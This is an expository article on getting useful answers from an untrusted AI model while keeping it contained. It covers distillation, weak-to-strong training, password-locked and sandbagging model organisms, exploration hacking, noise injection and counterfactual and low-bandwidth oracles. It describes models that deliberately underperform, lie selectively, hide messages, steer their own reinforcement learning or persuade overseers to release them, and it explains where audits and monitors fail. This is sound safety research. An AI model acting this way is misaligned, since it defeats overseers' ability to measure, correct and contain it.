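# Extracting useful knowledge from an untrusted AI model without deploying it

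## What it means to use a model without deploying it

An AI developer may have a model that does valuable work but that it does not trust. The model could behave well in every test and still have aims its developers never intended, and no current method can determine whether it does. Deleting the model would mean losing its work. Releasing it, or letting it operate freely on the company's own computers, would give it opportunities to act on any such aims. The developer can instead keep the model contained and extract its knowledge while letting out as little else as possible.

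Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that leads the field in mathematics and biology. Its staff have seen enough odd behaviour to doubt its aims, but not enough to be sure. They want its mathematical proofs and its knowledge of biology without giving it internet access or an account on the company's systems, or letting it talk at length with anyone.

Parts of this case have already happened. In May 2026 an internal model at OpenAI disproved a conjecture about the planar unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows barely faster than $n$ itself, as $n^{1+o(1)}$. The model's proof, as OpenAI (2026) reported, constructs arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for a fixed $\delta$ above zero and infinitely many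 values of $n$. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. They had to work from the text because, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model was not available to the public. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had temporarily paused staff access to the same model after limited internal use brought out unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations had missed.

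Anthropic has published similar results. In *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research model refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The model found the core algorithm with no human input, and the result comes with a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In biology, *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes an internal model that spent just under four weeks rewriting more than 30 open-source programs for predicting and designing biomolecules, making them about four times faster on average.

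The laboratory in the example wants the same kind of result as OpenAI and Anthropic, but under much stricter conditions. OpenAI's staff worked with their model directly, and Anthropic let its model edit and run software.

### Trusted and untrusted models

An *untrusted model* is one capable enough that its developers cannot rule out that it is strategically deceiving them. A *trusted model* is one they judge not to be hiding harmful aims, usually because it is too weak to hide them successfully. *Misalignment* means that a model has aims or tendencies that conflict with what its developers intend.

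The distinction between trusted and untrusted models comes from the literature on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) credits it to Buck Shlegeris, writing in 2023, and to a 2024 paper by Greenblatt and colleagues. Shlegeris's essay, *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, explains why the models that count as trusted are the weak ones. A model might behave well only because it has worked out that good behaviour serves its plans. Shlegeris knew of no reliable way to look for such plans directly, but developers can measure whether a model is capable of forming them. They can train it to answer questions about how a hostile AI should time its betrayal and about its own situation, such as how much of its code a person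 reads before running it, then test it on questions it has not seen. A model that still fails is very unlikely to be carrying out a long deception.

A reader of the essay pointed out that the argument assumes the model must think its strategy through in a single forward pass, the computation that produces the next piece of text. A model that has learned to spread its planning over many passes could fail the quiz and still scheme. Participants in the discussion agreed that the test holds only while models have no private scratchpad.

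Both labels describe what the developer knows, so even a well-meaning model is untrusted if it is clever enough that it *could* be scheming. Shlegeris thought there was a less than one-half chance that this kind of deception would become a notable problem before AI makes human workers obsolete, but considered that high enough to worry about. Scheming becomes harder to rule out as models become more capable, so developers can't vouch for the models with the most to offer. Shlegeris suspected in 2023 that GPT-4 would do fairly poorly on such a quiz, but it is hard to imagine clearing a general-purpose model on the same grounds once it can carry an original argument through algebraic number theory.

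### Degrees of non-deployment

Here, *deployment* means letting a model act on, or converse freely with, the outside world or the developer's own systems. This is broader than common usage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), for example, uses the word for releasing a system as a model, an application or a service. Writers on regulation therefore use a second term, *internal deployment*, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a provider may use a model only in-house for its entire lifetime. A company that says it has not deployed a model may therefore still be using it internally.

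Giving an untrusted model broad access inside the company is risky. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internally deployed models by the privileged tasks they carry out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models can often access training infrastructure, safety evaluations, security controls and the weights of other models. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had already argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, because waiting until release is too late. METR has since examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies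 plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

Internal use may also become the norm for the best models. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but those who expected internal use had a reason, since a model that speeds up its owner's research gives the owner an advantage.

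Delaney and colleagues divide the risk from an untrusted model into means, motive and opportunity. Isolating the model removes its opportunity to cause harm, but leaves its abilities (means) and aims (motive) unchanged. But a model that nobody runs yields nothing, and each step towards extracting knowledge from it restores a little of that opportunity.

Running the model is the smallest such step. It counts as one because the computers running the model are connected to other computers unless someone has disconnected them. The same is true of training. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI decided in October to stop its frontier models from reaching the internet while they train, after a series of incidents.

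Reading the model's answers opens a wider channel, because people can believe what they read, act on it and pass it on. How much the channel can carry depends on how much the model is allowed to write. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. Anthropic's 3-SAT result took 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). If that is around ten million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 700 hours to read it all, so in practice much of such an output goes unread.

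Running code that the model has written is a further step, because code has effects whether or not anybody has understood it, limited only by the permissions the machine grants it. In the biology case, Anthropic released all of the optimised code, so every scientist who installs it runs an internal model's work on a computer that the model never accessed. Nothing suggests that anything is wrong with that code, but a laboratory that doubted its model's aims would still have to count such a release as a form of contact with the world.

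Training another model on the text is the channel people overlook most easily, because it doesn't require running a program with special permissions or persuading anybody. Yet the text changes the new model's weights, and the new model may later work in places where the old one was never allowed. Delaney and colleagues warn of several forms of sabotage, including poisoning the data used to train later generations. They add that this damage could compound over time and be hard to detect.

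So an outsider learns little from being told only that a model "was not deployed". Anyone judging that claim needs to know which of these channels were open, how much could pass through each, and who or what was at the other end.

### Four routes out, and four ways to fail

A laboratory can go about the extraction in several ways, and it can combine them.

- It can ask for narrow answers, such as a yes or no, a number or a choice from a fixed list, so that there is little room for anything besides the answer.
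- It can ask for answers that it is able to check without trusting the model, as with a formal proof.
- It can train a trusted model on the untrusted model's outputs, put that trained model to work, and leave the original locked away.
- It can read the model's internals, the numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer, and look there for knowledge that the text does not give.

*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, to imitate the outputs of another, the *teacher*. It is common in industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) as a cheap way to move skills from large, expensive models to small ones with minimal loss of performance. In safety work, the hope is to transfer the teacher's skills without its bad aims. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from Redwood Research, which works on AI control,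 considers a student about the same size as the teacher, where the main saving is in training. If the teacher learned its skills by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success), copying them into a student costs far less than the original training did. A developer can therefore choose what to teach the student, check the result and try again.

Four things can go wrong, and each route is open to some of them more than to others.

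- The model withholds what it knows. When a model that could do better underperforms on purpose, the term is *sandbagging*.
- It answers falsely.
- It hides a message in an answer that looks innocent, a practice known as *steganography*. The message might be for another copy of itself, or for a later model that will train on the text.
- Its traits pass to whatever learns from it. This can happen even through data with no visible connection to the trait, which researchers call *subliminal learning*.

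Restricting a model to narrow answers leaves little room for a hidden message, but the model can still lie with a single bit. Checking a proof catches errors in it but doesn't detect whether the model withheld a better theorem. Training a student model is the method most likely to pass on the original model's traits, because the student is meant to learn from that model. Reading the model's internals avoids relying on what it says, provided the laboratory can interpret what it finds.

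### Mistakes and lies

Three of the four failures can happen without any intent to deceive. A model may fall short because the question was badly put, it may be wrong because the problem was too hard, and a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait without any intent on the teacher's part. Only the hidden message requires intent. *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes deception from hallucination, a model's confident invention of facts, by whether the behaviour is strategic. Delaney and colleagues make the same distinction when they exclude from their framework a model that writes bad code because the task exceeds its abilities.

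The difference determines which safeguards work. An honest model's errors don't depend on whether anyone will check the answer. They may cluster on hard questions, but a random sample of answers is still representative of the rest. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, checking 300 answers at random will turn up at least one error about 95% of the time. Asking the same question several times often helps too, as does asking the model to review its own work.

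A deceptive model can choose its errors, answering correctly 9,999 times and falsely in the one case that matters. The same 300 random checks would then have about a 3% chance of catching the false answer, even if the model can't tell which answers will be checked. If it can tell, the chance is zero. The model will repeat the lie when asked again, and its review of its own work isn't independent evidence. A good record on easy questions proves very little, because a patient deceiver would build one too. The laboratory therefore needs safeguards that hold for every answer the laboratory acts on, or that limit the harm a false answer can do.

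Those safeguards are expensive, so it would help to know in advance which sort of model one has, but usually one doesn't. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that collects real incidents, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may be pursuing a goal of its own, or it may have misread or forgotten its instructions. The study instructs its classifier to assume ordinary error when in doubt, but predicts that this explanation will become less plausible for some kinds of behaviour as models improve.

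That default suits a survey, which is of little use if it is full of false alarms, but it would suit the laboratory poorly. If the staff mistake a schemer for a clumsy model, their spot checks come back clean and they act on the one answer that the model deliberately made false. The opposite mistake only leads them to run unnecessary checks.

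## Getting the model to show what it knows

The laboratory wants its untrusted model to answer questions that its staff cannot. Developers usually make a model good at a task by showing it correct answers or rewarding it for producing them, so somebody has to know which answers are correct. The staff know the answers to the easier questions in mathematics and biology, but they can only guess at the answers to the questions they most want to ask.

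The model may not readily give the answers either. In *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to continue a text as the author probably would, mistakes included. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models could give better answers, but the prompt didn't bring them out. *Elicitation* means training or prompting a model so that it shows its full ability or knowledge.

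### Training a strong model on weak labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could bring out abilities beyond their own in the superhuman models they supervise. They had no superhuman model, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model. They reasoned that a model able to write complicated code probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor only has to indicate which task to do.

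Their procedure has three steps. Each uses *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples.

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This is the *weak supervisor*. Have it answer a fresh set of questions, and keep its answers, errors and all, as "weak labels".
2. Fine-tune a large model on the weak labels. This is the *strong student*.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the large model can do when its teacher makes no mistakes.

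The score for the whole exercise is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student trained on its labels gets 72%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 60%, for a PGR of 0. A student that reached the ceiling would have a PGR of 1, and one that did worse than its supervisor would have a negative PGR. A strong model shows *weak-to-strong generalization* when it outperforms the weaker supervisor whose labels it was trained on.

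Burns and colleagues ran this on models of the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the margin depended heavily on the task. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested, but later studies still use the procedure and the score.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
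|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (ethics, common sense, sentiment and others) | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term in the loss: median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
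| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra fine-tuning on the replies themselves, without the preferences: 10 to 20 points |

The preference task gave the worst results and is the closest to what human supervisors do when they train a chatbot. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

The confidence term deserves a closer look, because it produced the most striking number and because it causes trouble later. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards the weak label. The confidence loss pulls it towards a mixture of the weak label and the student's own opinion. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write it as

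$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the student gives to "yes", $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability, and $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold $t$. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student moves away from the target, and the weight $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.1, then with a threshold of one half the student's answer rounds to 0, and the target becomes 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. The weak label favoured "yes", but the training target favours "no". At these settings, the target favours the student's answer in every disagreement unless the supervisor is completely certain.

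### Why a student can beat its labels

A model can learn to give right answers from wrong ones. The best-understood explanation is that the student fails to learn some of its supervisor's mistakes. For a simple class of models, this explanation is geometric. Li and Cai (2026) set it out as follows in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, crediting the central identity to Charikar and colleagues.

Let $f$ be the correct answers and let the supervisor's labels be $g = f + e$, where $e$ is its error. The student fits the labels as closely as it can, but it can only represent some patterns. Split the error into a part $Pe$ that the student can represent and a part $Qe$ that it can't, with the two at right angles to each other. If the student can represent the correct answers, it will learn $s = f + Pe$. By Pythagoras, $\|e\|^2 = \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2$, so

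$$\underbrace{\|e\|^2}_{\text{supervisor's error}} - \underbrace{\|Pe\|^2}_{\text{student's error}} = \|Qe\|^2 = \underbrace{\|g - s\|^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The student's improvement over its supervisor exactly equals its remaining disagreement with the supervisor's labels after training. If the supervisor's mean squared error is 10 and the student cannot represent 7 of it, the student's error is 3. If the student also can't represent the correct answers perfectly, that shortfall reduces the gain, and the student may end up worse than its supervisor.

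This is exact only for squared error and for learners that respond linearly to their labels, such as a single trained layer on top of a frozen network. Nobody has proved it for the full fine-tuning of a language model. Still, the experiments with the GPT-4 family roughly match its predictions. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence loss worked mainly by reducing the student's agreement with those errors, and where it worked best, the student was correct more often than it agreed with the labels it was trained on.

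*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves a version for a small nonlinear network trained by gradient descent. The setting is like a collection of dog photographs, some showing a face, some a tail and some both. The weak model can learn only the face, so it does no better than chance on photographs with just a tail. But it correctly labels photographs showing both, and from these the student can learn that tails also mean dog. The student then gets the tail-only photographs right. With plenty of data, this correction happens early in training. If training continues until the student fits every label, it memorises the wrong ones too, and its error rises back to nearly the weak model's level.

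Burns and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 points compared with training to the end. But finding that point required the correct answers, and a supervisor who had them wouldn't need the method. Choosing the stopping point with the weak labels alone gave only part of the improvement.

### When the gain disappears

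In the original experiments, the supervisor had trained on the same kind of question it later labeled. The laboratory's staff would be in a worse position, because they want the model to answer questions beyond what they have studied. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained weak supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs damaged in 19 different ways. For 11 kinds of damage, the strong student performed worse than its weak supervisor, because training on the labels had reduced the ability it was supposed to reveal.

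Their remedy uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. The student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree. Training then alternates between adjusting the student and adjusting the supervisors' weights. The most accurate supervisor usually received the most weight, even though the student had seen no correct labels. The method outperformed competing methods by more than 30% on unfamiliar data.

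A laboratory can't rely on this happening every time. Li and Cai show that the most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher, because the student's accuracy depends on which errors it inherits. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' large errors lie in a direction that the student can represent. They also construct two worlds in which the supervisors, the student and all the unlabelled data are identical and only the truth differs. Training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other. A laboratory can't work out which of these worlds it is in from unlabelled data, however much it has. Comparing supervisors shows how they differ but doesn't reveal errors they all share, which is a real worry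 when they are colleagues who learned from the same textbooks.

A limited number of correct labels settles the question. In Li and Cai's setting, the number needed depends on the number of candidate supervisors and how close they are in merit, and it does not grow with the size of the student's representation. So if the staff can establish a few dozen answers in the new area with certainty, by experiment or proof, they will probably do better to use them to choose and weight supervisors than to train the model directly.

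Lang and colleagues use weak labels only where they seem necessary. They train the strong model to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, using other datasets for which correct answers exist. Where the predicted probability exceeds 0.8, they train the model on its own answer. Otherwise they train it on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as student, this raised the PGR from 46% to 65% on science questions and from 21% to 35% on everyday reasoning questions. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the PGR was only 15%, compared with 4% for plain fine-tuning and minus 11% for the confidence loss that had done well in 2023.

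### From willing models to untrusted ones

All of these experiments measured success against correct answers. A laboratory that asks questions beyond its own knowledge has no ceiling to compare with, so it can't calculate the PGR for the questions it cares about. It can calculate the PGR for questions with known answers and hope that the figure carries over, but there are several reasons to doubt that it would.

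Burns and colleagues note that their models had read human-level answers to similar questions in pretraining, which may have made the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. They also found that, for the largest models, putting five worked examples in the prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks. An original proof or an unpublished fact about a protein appears in no training text, and nobody knows whether weak labels would bring out such knowledge as readily if the model had worked it out for itself.

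Their other reason is that a GPT-4 model has seen few examples of the errors a GPT-2-sized model makes, but an enormous number of human errors. It may learn to predict what its human supervisor would say, which would fit the labels well, and report that instead of what it knows. In the geometry above, a student that can represent all of its supervisor's errors copies all of them and does no better than the supervisor. Larger students copied fewer errors, but this is reassuring only if the errors are hard for large models to predict, and human errors probably aren't.

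The most important difference here is that none of the students was trying to resist. They were pretrained models with no known reason to give anything but their best answer, and the more successful methods take advantage of this. The confidence loss makes the student's own answer half of its training target, so if an untrusted model gives a false answer with confidence, the loss will train it to be more confident in that answer. Selective training has a similar weakness, because a model could answer honestly on the datasets used to establish what it knows and falsely on the one that matters. It would then get a high score for knowledge and be trained on its own false answers. Both methods are reasonable for a model that is just badly prompted, but a supervisor who uses them on an untrusted model gives up their main source of influence over it.

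### Recovering ability that a model hides

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is hard to study where it occurs naturally, because a model that does it well looks like a model that can't do the task. Researchers therefore use *model organisms*, which are models they have given a known flaw so they can test methods for finding or removing it. A *password-locked model* performs well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise performs like a much weaker model. Researchers can use the password to measure the model's full ability, then see how much of it they can recover without the password.

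Greenblatt and colleagues tried this in 2024 on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and critiquing faulty code. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations in one branch of mathematics also recovered ability in the others, and demonstrations in programming helped recover mathematical ability when the same model had both abilities hidden. Demonstrations from a subject in which the model's ability wasn't hidden helped much less.

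Supervisors may have no source of good demonstrations if the model's hidden ability exceeds anything they can do. When the team used demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than the weaker model but often well short of its own best, and adding more demonstrations didn't help. This is another case of weak-to-strong generalization, but with a model that doesn't show its full ability, and it is the more realistic case for the laboratory.

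Rewarding the model for correct answers, without showing it demonstrations, recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism. This worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating one so weak that it almost never produced a correct solution, because there was then hardly anything to reward. The paper warns that the lock is a simple rule, and that a model with its own reasons for hiding an ability might hide it in more complicated ways. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

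Those experimenters knew which models were locked. The UK AI Security Institute, with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a test in which the investigators weren't told which models were hiding their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, or "sandbagged". Some of the three benign models had distracting habits, such as piling up double negatives or switching between languages. A blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

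In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers with over 90% confidence, and judged one of the two actual sandbaggers to be the only model safe to deploy. One of the models it wrongly flagged was an exact copy of the small, trusted model the team had been given for comparison, with added layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, and mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

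Prompting misled them the most. They had expected a sandbagger to improve sharply under the right prompt, but benign models often improved just as much, sometimes in response to irrelevant text. Reading the models' internal activity (discussed further in a later section) correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the team didn't trust the method enough to act on it.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a test problem, then kept the version that improved most. This exposed the sandbagger the team had missed. The team ran out of time to test the other sandbagger this way, but later analysis showed that the method would have exposed it on the hacking exercises where it underperformed. A single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both models.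 The team's final score was still only two out of five, partly because honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so it remained under suspicion.

Such false alarms are a serious defect for an auditor but hardly matter to the laboratory, which wants the best answers the model can give and benefits if training improves an honest model. Taylor and colleagues also distinguish removing sandbagging from detecting it, and recommend that developers train on the same kind of task that they mean to test. Training on other tasks helped against the model that underperformed on every task, but failed against the one that underperformed selectively. Training the models not to refuse requests did not help.

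The result is limited because there was one blue team, both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same base model, and every test had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

Another technique needs no demonstrations. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes adding random noise to a model's weights and measuring how its score changes. Noise normally lowers the score, but a sandbagging model sometimes improves at first, presumably because the noise disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability. In the 2024 experiments, this distinguished sandbagging models from ordinary ones across several models and datasets. When Taylor and colleagues tried a related method after their game, adding noise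 to the models' internal activity, the results were less clear and included false alarms. A rise in score under noise is a good reason to investigate further, but a model that shows no rise may still be sandbagging.

### When the model controls its own training data

Fine-tuning on demonstrations leaves the model little room to interfere, because the laboratory writes the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the attempts itself, so training can't reward an ability that never appears in them.

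Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, study what happens when a model takes advantage of this. *Exploration hacking* is their term for a model's strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning in order to influence what the training does to it. In one widely used method the model answers each question several times, and training strengthens or weakens answer $i$ in proportion to

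$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and spread of the rewards for that question. If all the attempts are equally bad, every $r_i$ equals the mean and the rewards teach the model nothing. A model doesn't have to be perfectly consistent to achieve this. Suppose it could solve a whole class of problems but lets a correct solution slip once in 100,000 attempts. A training run with ten attempts at each of 1,000 problems has about one chance in ten of seeing even a single success.

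A model that holds back during training can produce several different reward curves. If it avoids good answers, its reward stays flat, as it would if the task were too hard. It may instead let its reward rise and then level off well below what it could achieve. Or it may score highly while always choosing the kind of solution it prefers, so that the training run looks like a success. A healthy-looking reward curve is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory has elicited everything a model can do.

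Jang and colleagues built model organisms that deliberately underperform, then tried to restore their full performance. One passed about 65% of the tests on ordinary programming tasks and about 20% on tasks it classified as safety evaluations. Reinforcement learning did not raise the lower figure in the more thoroughly trained version. Another model, tested on biology questions, became *less* accurate in the setting where it held back, even though the training rewarded accuracy. In 2024, reinforcement learning had mostly worked on password-locked models, which imitated a weaker model rather than following a strategy for underperforming, as the newer ones do.

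Training on demonstrations worked where training with rewards had failed. On the biology questions, ten steps of fine-tuning on good examples raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. In programming, about 100 steps on successful examples from a smaller model restored even the most resistant model. The laboratory can therefore get examples from a smaller, trusted model, provided that this model can solve at least some of the problems and the laboratory can reliably check its work.

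Detection also went better than in the auditing game. A separate language model, reading only the final answers, could tell the resisting models from honest but less capable ones, and adding noise to the weights produced the temporary improvement that suggests deliberate underperformance. But these models reasoned openly about underperforming, and the experiment had no red team trying to make honest models look like resisting ones. Jang and colleagues call their detection results encouraging but expected, and say that stealthier models have yet to be built and tested.

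They also examined whether frontier models would consider such a strategy without special training. Given enough information about their situation, some models reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration, and they did so more often when they had picked up the information from their surroundings than when the instructions stated it. The team found that the models could already reason this way but were held back by a weak tendency to act on such plans.

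If demonstrations can stop a model from holding back and rewards can then improve the abilities that appear, it makes sense to use both. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tests this combination on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, with supervisors too weak to fully verify the model's work. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reliably restored the performance of models trained to sandbag. Fine-tuning comes first because reinforcement learning needs some good attempts to reward. Of all the experiments, this one is closest to the laboratory's situation, because the model was both stronger than its supervisors and holding back.

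The tasks were short, however. A long research project would give a model many more chances for subtle sabotage, such as reading the wrong data file, as The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* points out. The method also works only if the model can't tell training from real use. If it can, it may perform well in training and hold back afterwards.

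A laboratory that never deploys its model has some advantage here, because it decides every question the model sees. It can mix training questions with real ones and give them the same format, but it can't easily disguise their content. Training with rewards requires questions that somebody can mark, while the real questions are ones nobody has answered, and a model that knows the literature can often recognise an open problem. The staff can narrow the difference by training on problems that look just as open to the model, because their solutions appeared after its training data ended or because colleagues have solved them but not yet published.

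## Restricting the model to narrow answers

Training can make a model's answers better without making them safe to read. The laboratory can limit the damage from a bad answer by deciding beforehand what form answers may take. An AI system restricted to answering questions is called an *oracle*. The oldest version of the proposal is to shut a powerful system inside a computer with one output channel and no other way to act, and ask it how to cure cancer. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, thought this only moderately promising and expected it to work for a short period at best, but considered it worth studying because aligning a powerful system looked so difficult.

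### Why answering questions is not harmless

People ask questions to act on the answers, so whoever supplies the answers has some control over what people do. Suppose a system earns a reward when its forecast of a company's share price proves accurate. It can study the company to make its forecast, but predicting a price of zero and causing investors to panic and sell may well be more reliable.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider the worst case. They assume that the computer is perfectly sealed, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and that escaping would bring it more reward than anything else could. They also assume that, besides its other possible outputs $o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n$, the oracle could produce at least one output $e$ that would eventually get it released. This might be a persuasive plea, a bribe, a threat, or a plausible answer whose side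 effects lead to its release. Under these assumptions, an oracle that maximises its reward will find $e$ and give it. Nobody knows how easy such an output would be to find, though in informal role-playing experiments the person playing the oracle persuaded the supervisor to release it surprisingly often.

Careful reading is a weaker defence than it sounds. Miller and colleagues imagine a chess player with an adviser far stronger than any human, who may want the player to win or to lose. A hostile adviser won't suggest obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It will suggest moves that look good but fail several moves later. A friendly adviser also has trouble convincing the player, since the best move often looks strange and a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can. Miller and colleagues proposed training such advisers to find out how probable it must be that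 the adviser is friendly before the player benefits from listening, but they did not train any. In their plan, the player chooses a move before hearing the advice, and may then only keep it or switch to a move the adviser proposed. Laboratory staff can already use the same idea by writing down their own answer before seeing the model's. They can then see exactly where the model changed their minds and check those cases hardest.

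Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs. The *counterfactual oracle* can still produce $e$ but gains nothing by doing so, and the *low-bandwidth oracle* can't produce $e$ at all.

### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer.

1. The staff ask for a quantity $F$ that a later measurement will settle.
2. The oracle gives its answer, $o$, which nobody reads yet.
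3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call hiding it an *erasure*, $E$.
4. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down. Only then do the staff read $o$.
5. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the true value of $F$, compares it with $o$ and pays the reward.

The reward is

$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o)$$

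where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it isn't. $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the oracle's average score is highest when it reports the value it really expects. A common choice is $S = -(F-o)^2$, the squared error with a minus sign.

Suppose the draw hides 1 answer in 100, and the staff ask how many of 100 cell cultures will survive a treatment. The oracle predicts that 50 will survive if nobody reads its answer, with a standard deviation of 10. Reporting 50 gives an average squared error of 100, so the expected reward is $0.01 \times (-100) = -1$. Now suppose that an answer of 90 would excite the staff so much that they would connect the machine to the internet. In 99 cases out of 100 they read the answer and connect the machine, but the oracle has already received a reward of zero. In the remaining case nobody reads the answer, which is 40 too high, and the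 average squared error is $100 + 40^2 = 1{,}700$. The expected reward for reporting 90 is therefore −17, much worse than for the honest answer of 50. Hiding 1 answer in 1,000 would divide both expected rewards by ten, and the honest answer would still be better.

The design works only if the oracle can't influence the draw or the automatic scorer. Under this scoring rule the reward is never above zero, so the oracle always does at least as well when its answer is not hidden, and it would gain by rigging the draw if it could. Critics have said that the design only moves the difficulty to the scoring system, which must be built so that a superhuman intelligence can't corrupt it, even though nobody may look at the answers being scored. The usual reply is that the scorer can be extremely simple. A program that subtracts one number from another gives the oracle less to attack than a human reader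 does, but this reply is harder to believe when the scorer is a machine-learning model comparing two texts.

The design is also slow. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so it takes about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 training examples. In the hidden cases, the staff must also carry out the measurement without having seen the answer. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if the staff will test the treatment when the draw hides the answer.

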